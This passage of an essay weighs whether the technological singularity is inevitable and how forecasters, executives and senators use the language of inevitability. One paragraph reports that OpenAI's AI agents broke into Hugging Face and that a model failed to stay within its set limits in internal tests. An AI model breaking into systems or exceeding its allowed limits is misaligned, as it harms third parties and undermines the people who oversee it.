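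The essay *Are technologies inevitable* treats the underlying question as one of path dependence, or how much the starting point affects where technology ends up. Critics of Mechanize think it has a large effect. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can choose to advance some technologies ahead of others. A critique summarised in the forum post *Human agency at stake* holds that the branches of the technological tree diverge rather than converge. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to go through. People make this decision both when they invent something and when they adopt it.

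*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that Mechanize ignores how human agency might change. Humanity is not well coordinated now, Kulveit writes, but it has been becoming more so, and a civilisation with its own intentions could choose among technologies. This is a fair objection to a claim of certainty, but as a forecast it has the weakness Popper identified, because it also relies on a trend that may not last.

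Finally, the essay predicts that machines will take over human work. This is a smaller claim than a singularity, since full automation need not lead to runaway progress. The essay also concedes that people can choose the date, since it presents the remaining choice as whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it.

### Technologies that people held back

Human cloning is the strongest example of restraint. Scientists have cloned many mammals since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Barnett and colleagues accept this as a counterexample, but explain that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any real advantage and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They are right that the comparison with AI is weak, since a company that gives up AI may lose its customers within a year, while a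 country that gave up cloning lost almost nothing. But their explanation narrows their thesis from the claim that nobody can steer technology to the claim that nobody can resist technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages.

The United States nearly stopped building nuclear reactors, but Americans could burn coal and gas instead, so Barnett and colleagues think the country gave up little. They see no comparable substitute for AI. But people can already do the work in most of its present uses, at a higher cost. The comparison with nuclear power fails more clearly because Americans restricted a technology that already existed, and other countries kept building reactors. That experience can't show whether anyone could prevent a technology from being invented anywhere.

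One argument for inevitability takes nuclear weapons as the true test, because they have no substitute and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. However, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could make them, and as Shulman and Armstrong note, nobody has used one in war since 1945. Treaties, alliances and fear have evidently had some effect. But all this restraint came after the first bombs, and an intelligence explosion might not give rivals time to see the danger and agree on limits.

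Barnett and colleagues also list restraints that failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers without stopping Protestantism, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery but smugglers carried the designs abroad, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. In each case, a government tried to keep something from people who wanted it and did not share its fears. All three cases involved information that was easy to copy. A trained AI model is similar, since a thief could copy it, but training a new one takes an enormous number of chips.

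Neither side's list is a fair sample. Historians probably undercount successful bans, because the technologies they stopped are less well known than those that spread despite a ban. Supporters of restraint may count as successes some technologies that nobody wanted much anyway.

### Certain, likely or unknowable

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about transformative AI depend less on technical knowledge than on three questions that science currently can't settle. Sceptics disagree among themselves about these questions, as believers do. "Weak" sceptics such as Modis are willing to forecast the distant future but expect slower growth. "Strong" sceptics reject such forecasts or give them little weight.

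| Question | To call transformation certain | To call it likely | To doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can something that is not alive be intelligent, and could people tell? | Yes, beyond doubt | Probably | Perhaps not |
| How far ahead can anyone forecast technology? | As far as the singularity, from the whole of history | Decades, with a wide margin | About ten years, or not reliably at all |
| Will new ideas outpace the obstacles to progress? | Yes, always | Probably, for long enough | They may only keep pace, or fall behind |

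People who call transformation certain need all three answers in the second column to be correct. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73 per cent sure of all three. This is the main reason the "likely" position is easier to defend. Sceptics also make assumptions. The philosopher John Searle's doubts about machine intelligence rest on a theory of the mind, and the economist Daron Acemoglu looks no more than ten years ahead, so he cannot rule out a transformation after that.

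Fisher and Severini suspect that the faith behind the stronger forecasts has partly influenced the moderate ones. When Bostrom argued in 2014 that human-level AI was likely by mid-century, he rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organisers had run, and people who attend such events probably take the idea seriously already. This is a good reason to discount the surveys, though it doesn't show that the respondents were wrong.

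The two political scientists overstate how hard it is to answer these questions with evidence. Cunningham and colleagues have already made a rough estimate of whether new ideas in AI research outpace the obstacles, and better data could improve it. Whether a machine is truly intelligent also matters less than it seems, because one that only imitated thought could still speed up research.

### What people chose in 2026

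Several decisions by OpenAI in 2026 tested the claim that nobody can slow AI down. In August the company announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

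A company can therefore stop when it fears what its own systems might do, even in the middle of a race. But these were one company's decisions about its own models, so they can't show that all its rivals would stop together. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei addressed that problem by proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. In the game above, the evaluators would provide verification, and the agreements would give each side a reason to expect the others to wait. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Anthropic released a more capable model ten days after the essay appeared.

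US President Donald Trump refused to slow AI development, and the Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. His refusal makes a coordinated slowdown less likely, but it is weak evidence that a singularity is inevitable, because another president could reverse his decision.

At most, these pauses all changed dates. A two-week halt delays a company's next model by about two weeks, or by less if its researchers catch up afterwards. To prevent a singularity, every developer able to cause one would have to hold back for as long as the technology remained feasible, and nobody attempted that in 2026. But a delay can turn into prevention if conditions change while it lasts. When families became smaller, world population left the curve that led to von Foerster's infinite point, rather than reaching that point a few decades late.

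## How is inevitability conveyed, and what effect does it have?

A writer can make a singularity sound certain through wording alone, even though none of those arguments shows that it must come. Researchers have documented this style in Kurzweil's latest book, executives' essays and US Senate hearings. The style's effect on what people support or do is much less clear, because no published experiment appears to have tested it directly.

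### Wording that makes a forecast sound settled

The simplest way to convey inevitability is to write "will" without giving a probability. Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, predicted that within 25 years machine intelligence "will match the range and subtlety of human intelligence" and then soar past it. The jacket of his 2024 book has three more such predictions, for the end of this decade, the 2030s and 2045. Kurzweil is a little more careful inside the book, where he writes that long-term trends "suggest" 2045, and that people will transform life for the better by then if they can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges. "Yet if we fail, our very survival is in question," he adds. The jacket omits this condition and reads "we can and will transform life on Earth profoundly for the better".

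A writer can also make progress the subject of the sentence, so that it seems to act by itself. "Progress has continued to accelerate in defiance of the doubters," Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992. He credits a computer's victory over Kasparov five years later to "the relentless doubling of computer power every year". Kurzweil's sentence omits the IBM engineers who designed special chess chips for the machine. A reader told that doubling beat Kasparov has no reason to ask whether IBM might have cancelled the project.

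Metaphors from nature also convey inevitability. "You can't stop the river of advances," Kurzweil said in January 2020, according to the web page *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. He compared ethical debates to stones in a stream that the water runs around, and said that such debates had not held up any of these technologies for even a week. Safety concerns have since held up some of OpenAI's training for two weeks.

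Exact dates make a forecast read like a schedule. "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity," Kurzweil writes in 2024, and he calculates that babies born that year will be just finishing college when it happens. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, in The New Republic, remarks that "there was no schedule until Kurzweil started writing about it". Once readers accept the schedule, they tend to ask whether the singularity is late rather than whether it is coming. But a date is misleading only when the forecaster leaves out how likely it is, and it also lets people check the forecast. This is one reason supporters admire Kurzweil. "He predicts timelines," Diamandis writes approvingly in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*.

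Kurzweil appeals to evolution by dividing the history of the universe into six epochs. The first four brought atoms, DNA, brains and human technology. In the fifth, he predicts, people will merge with their machines, and the sixth "is where our intelligence spreads throughout the universe". He describes it in the present tense, as if it already existed. Putting the two predictions in the same numbered list as four past epochs makes them look like the rest of a sequence already under way.

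Finally, a forecaster can introduce sceptics to prove them wrong. Kasparov plays this part in Kurzweil's 2005 book, and AI researchers do so in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, where Kurzweil says that experts who once rejected his date "now basically agree with me". Answering objections is good practice, and the 2005 book does so at length, under names such as "the Criticism from Malthus". It becomes misleading when readers hear only about the doubters who turned out to be wrong. Many people also doubted Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019, and the doubters were right about a large share of them.

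### Sarosiek on the latest book

The philosopher Sarosiek uses the phrase "rhetoric of inevitability" in her 2025 review of Kurzweil's latest book. She argues that he writes about technology in the language of salvation and destiny, which turns his forecast into "a secular eschatology", a doctrine of humanity's final destiny without a god. In her view, his confidence in the dates 2029 and 2045 rests less on data than on a conviction that acceleration is built into reality.

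One of her examples is the headline "Diligent People Will Achieve Longevity Escape Velocity by Around 2030". It is on page 188, near the end of a chapter that begins on page 111, and doesn't open a chapter as she writes, but this error does not affect her point. However, the headline differs from the text below it, and the promise grows as people repeat it.

| Where the forecast appears | Who will reach escape velocity |
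|---|---|
| Text of the 2024 book | "The most diligent and informed people" |
| Headline in the book | "Diligent people" |
| Kurzweil on stage at South by Southwest, 2024 | "You", "if you're diligent" |
| A magazine's report on the book, 2024 | "Humans" |

The extract *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how* (2024) also contains the text, *Machines of Loving Grace* has the stage version, and Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) has the last version. Including the word "diligent" makes the forecast less bold and harder to disprove, because anyone who dies at the usual age may not have been diligent enough.

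Sarosiek's other main example is the book's last chapter, a dialogue between Kurzweil and a sceptic called Cassandra. When Cassandra asks whether Kurzweil anticipates a neural network powerful enough "to exceed all human capabilities by 2029", he replies "Correct." Sarosiek calls Cassandra a "rhetorical prop" and writes that "skepticism is voiced only to be neutralized". Cassandra also asks who will control the technology and who will benefit, and Sarosiek finds that Kurzweil treats these questions as technical problems.

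The quoted exchange is weaker evidence than she suggests. Cassandra asks what Kurzweil anticipates, and "Correct" is a truthful answer, although he could have added how sure he was. Her name is also an odd choice for a sceptic whom readers are meant to dismiss, because in Greek myth Cassandra's warnings were all true. Kurzweil (2022), in *A conversation on creating a mind*, says he includes conversations in all his books to reach readers of all ages and backgrounds. That explains the format but not why the sceptic gets such short answers. Still, a one-sided dialogue can defend a true claim. Galileo was right that the Earth goes round the Sun, though he argued for it in a dialogue where the defender of the old astronomy loses every argument.

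Her complaint about control has better support. In the magazine extract, Kurzweil answers the worry that only the rich will be able to afford longer lives by pointing out that mobile phones were expensive and worked badly thirty years ago, and that billions of people now own them. That is a reasonable argument about price, but it does not address who decides how people may use a technology. On simulated drug trials, he expects political uncertainty and "bureaucratic resistance", but concludes that "ultimately the effectiveness of the technology will win out".

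Sarosiek does not mention Kurzweil's warning that humanity may not survive if it fails to meet the challenges. But the warning concerns only whether the singularity will go well, and Kurzweil still takes its arrival for granted. He describes the coming years as humanity's "final approach", the term for the last stage of a flight before landing.

### Is the singularity a religious prophecy?

Critics have compared the singularity to religion for decades. Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He found that the predictions of Moravec, Kurzweil and others shared three features with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world: dissatisfaction with the present world, a perfect new world arriving soon, and new bodies for people to live in there. Kurzweil's plans to defeat ageing and recreate his father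 fit this pattern closely.

The science journalist John Horgan is blunter, calling the movement a "cult" and the singularity the "rapture of the geeks" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. He describes the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he debated Kurzweil, as "a revival meeting for the faithful". He also rejects the argument that the idea deserves respect because successful people believe it. He writes that he knows accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, but that their faith does not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

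The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political argument in a 2024 article. They treat belief in the singularity as one of seven related ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI, and trace those ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that companies use the promise of benefiting all humanity to avoid responsibility for harming people now. This objection would matter even if the promised future were possible, because a company could predict it correctly and still mistreat people in the meantime.

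A resemblance to religion does not make a forecast false. In the 1930s, a warning that one bomb could destroy a city would have sounded like scripture, but physicists soon built the bomb. The comparison gives readers a reason to check for wishful thinking, although the tests comparing forecasters' dates with their life expectancies found little sign of it. Horgan himself says his doubts rest on science. He answers Kurzweil's argument from the small size of the genome by pointing out that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding more complexity, and that medicine had gained little in the ten years after the first draft of the human genome.

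Kurzweil has answered the charge too. In his 2005 book he acknowledged similarities with religious hopes but denied that he had been looking for a substitute for faith. He told the website Edge that his interest came from being an inventor. Most inventors fail, he said, because the market is not ready for their products, so he began to study trends to time his own. This is a plausible account of how he started, but a forecaster's motive, whether practical or religious, does not determine whether the forecast is true. His bet on the Turing test is a better answer because, unlike most prophets, he named a date, a test and a sum of money, and so agreed to terms under which he could be proved wrong.

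### What executives write

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examined how leaders of the AI industry write about technology. He identified 19 executives and investors with power over how AI develops, found 32 suitable texts, and kept two by each of the seven people who had written the most. Those seven included Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025.

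He labelled sentences that expressed excessive trust in technology and sentences that challenged it, then counted each kind per thousand words. Statements of core beliefs counted double. For example, if a 2,000-word essay had six sentences presenting technology as the engine of progress, they would add six points, because they occur three times per thousand words and each counts twice. The final score is the points for sentences expressing this trust minus the points for sentences challenging it.

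In 10 of the 14 texts, the writer combined a utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. In 13, the writer acknowledged a risk but then justified it, played it down or offered a fix. The remaining text, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged no risks.

The first figure does not show how many of these people call progress inevitable, because Pérez-Urbina used one label for sentences that present technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress. Someone can think that vaccines were the main cause of better health without thinking that anyone was bound to invent them. His close readings can also be too strict, because if a hedge counts as certainty, writers can hardly avoid the charge of calling progress inevitable. For example, Altman wrote that in future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". Pérez-Urbina notices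 the "can" but thinks the sentence still presents the outcome as inevitable or highly likely.

A writer can be very optimistic without using the rhetoric of inevitability. Amodei's 2024 essay, for example, was hopeful about the benefits of powerful AI but rejected the idea that technology brings progress by itself. Pérez-Urbina calls this "Benign Techno-Optimism", though he suspects that it could also help the industry avoid stricter oversight.

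Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Pichai, for instance, wrote in favour of regulation in 2020 and about a "golden age of innovation" in 2025. But two texts per person are little evidence of a trend, and Pérez-Urbina warns that a different audience or occasion could explain a change.

### What senators said

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages from about 15 hours of recordings into themes. By her count, most of the witnesses came from the technology industry, although she gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

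One of Leach's three themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and said of a pause in its development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that industry witnesses spread the idea that AI is inevitable and that senators who accepted it stopped considering laws to slow AI down.

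Her quotations show that senators and executives used the same language, but not that the senators learned it from the witnesses. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Blumenthal's remark, at the second, was a prediction about politics, not a claim that no one can control technology. That September he and Senator Josh Hawley still proposed requiring companies to have a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced AI. A politician who thinks a technology is unstoppable may give up on banning it and try to control it instead.

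People who describe advanced AI as inevitable may still want to slow its development. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told senators that human-level AI would be worth at least 14 quadrillion dollars and called this value "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". A few months earlier, he had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

Leach's stronger point is that the industry's testimony was contradictory, because witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also warned that strict laws would hold it back. They could avoid the contradiction by saying that AI will come anyway and that regulation would only decide which country leads, and Dally did argue for preserving the American lead. But regulation would then still affect who builds AI and how fast, so lawmakers would have something to decide even if AI were inevitable.

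### From manifestos to policy

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. It concludes that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt their preferred solution, though they disagree about almost everything else. MIRI warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, Andreessen wants to develop AI as fast as possible, and DAIR focuses on the harm that AI does to marginalised people now.

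The word "unless" weakens this conclusion because it makes the forecast conditional. A doctor who says that a patient will die without surgery still thinks the death might be prevented. Similarly, MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch" for AI development, and DAIR argues that people should sometimes refuse to build a system at all. Neither proposal would make sense if the future were settled. But all three texts convey urgency, which may lead readers to overlook more modest policies.

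Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in government documents. A 2025 order by Trump, for example, called on the United States to "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI. They also cite Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that official AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable. But they admit that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route. A government might also invest in AI for ordinary economic reasons and call it inevitable afterwards, to justify the expense.

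### What experiments have tested

Close reading can show what people wrote and how often, but not whether an audience believed it or acted differently because of it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read one of two forecasts that differ only in their certainty. One group might read that superhuman AI "will" arrive by 2045, and the other that it has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then. Both groups would then answer the same questions about regulation, investment and their own plans.

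The closest experiments tested other kinds of framing. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans information that presented AI's effect on the environment as good or bad. Positive messages made people less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-based technology. Framing can therefore change opinions about AI policy, at least for the length of a survey. But these messages described AI as beneficial or harmful, not as inevitable, and claims of inevitability could have different effects.

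Two other experiments study beliefs about how technology will affect work, but neither isolates the belief that nobody can stop AI. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko told people how technology would affect different kinds of jobs, then asked about regulating AI. In a registered trial called *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, participants watch videos that present AI as either replacing workers or helping them. The researchers then measure participants' views on regulation, personal expectations and behaviour.

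An experiment on inevitability would not be hard to run. With about 1,000 people in each group, researchers would usually detect a difference of six percentage points in support for a policy. But they would have to ask about several policies separately. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is unstoppable might support a ban less, because it now seems pointless, but support retraining workers more. A single question about "regulation" could show no change because the two reactions cancel out.

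Opinion polls suggest that years of confident forecasts have not made most Americans give up on controlling AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it had an interest in the result. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* also found that people in both main parties thought the government had done too little. Neither poll shows what people would have thought without the forecasts. Support for regulation might have been higher, or the forecasts might have caused the alarm behind it.

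### Forecasts that change their own chances

A public forecast can change the event it describes. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton called one type of such forecast a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his example, a false rumour that a sound bank is failing leads its customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Suppose that investors will fund superhuman AI only if a trusted forecaster puts its chance of success above 50 per cent, and that their money would raise the actual chance from 10 per cent to 80. Now suppose instead that the money is already available, and that governments will restrict the work if the forecast is above 50 per cent. The restrictions would cut the actual chance from 80 per cent to 10.

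| Published forecast | Actual chance if investors respond | Actual chance if governments respond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |

When investors respond, each forecast is correct once published, although the two contradict each other. Solomonoff called such predictions "self-conforming". When governments respond, both forecasts are badly wrong. A forecaster can still be right if the response is gradual. For example, if the chance starts at 80 per cent and falls by 0.7 points for each percentage point in the forecast, a forecast of 47 per cent leads to an actual chance of about 47 per cent.

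Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require and when. Equipment makers planned their research to meet those dates because they expected everyone else to do the same. The forecast could not have overcome a physical limit, but it helped thousands of companies keep pace with one another. Some of the progress in Kurzweil's long-run trend therefore happened because people were trying to match the forecast.

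Belief in the singularity has also attracted money and talent. Horgan reports that the founders of Google helped Kurzweil establish Singularity University, where executives and investors paid up to $25,000 for a course. Two founders of the AI company DeepMind met the investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became one of its first backers. Google later bought DeepMind, which became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. These cases show how a forecast can bring people together, but they do not show how much longer it would have taken to build such AI without the forecast.

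Bareis and Katzenbach describe a "lock-in" effect once the money is spent, in which investors expect a return and politicians have to deliver what they promised. Rivalry between countries can create similar pressure, since a government that expects its competitors to build superhuman AI has a reason to try to build it first.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as von Foerster hoped when he published his doomsday date. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that many computers would misread the new date, and companies repaired so many of them that little went wrong. MIRI's warnings have the same purpose. But forecasters cannot choose how people react. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI by interesting many people in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Yudkowsky had spent years warning that AGI could kill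 everyone, but not all readers who believed it was possible and close concluded that they should stay away from it.

### Does firm language help people prepare?

Supporters argue that confident forecasts are useful because people are slow to react to exponential change. Kurzweil tells the story of a lake owner who sees lily pads covering less than 1 per cent of the water and decides that it is safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, so if they double every three days, they cover the lake in about three weeks. He returns to find his fish dead. A vague warning about growth might not have kept him at home, but a date would have. (The pads do stop growing when they run out of lake.)

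Diamandis praises Kurzweil's latest book as "a survival guide". He writes on its jacket that accurate forecasts can decide whether people end up "surfing atop the tsunami of change" or being crushed by it. Kurzweil argues similarly in the introduction that people who anticipate the changes can help make them safe. Dates are more useful than vague warnings to someone choosing a career or planning a power station.

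But people can prepare for an event without believing that it is certain. Homeowners buy fire insurance although most houses never burn down. In general, it is worth preparing if

p·L > C

where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss that preparation would prevent, and C is its cost. Suppose that a worker could avoid a loss of 100,000 dollars by taking a course that costs 5,000. The course is worth taking if the chance of losing the job to AI is above 5 per cent, so the worker does not need to hear that it "will" happen.

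Certainty makes a difference only when preparation is expensive. If the same worker would have to give up 60,000 dollars in earnings to train for a new profession, retraining is worthwhile only if the chance is above 60 per cent. A forecaster who privately thinks it is 30 per cent but writes "will" would mislead the worker into retraining. Such a forecast could likewise mislead someone into no longer saving for old age because they expect medicine and abundance to arrive by 2030. A forecaster who gave the date and its probability would warn both people just as early and let them decide how much to risk on it.
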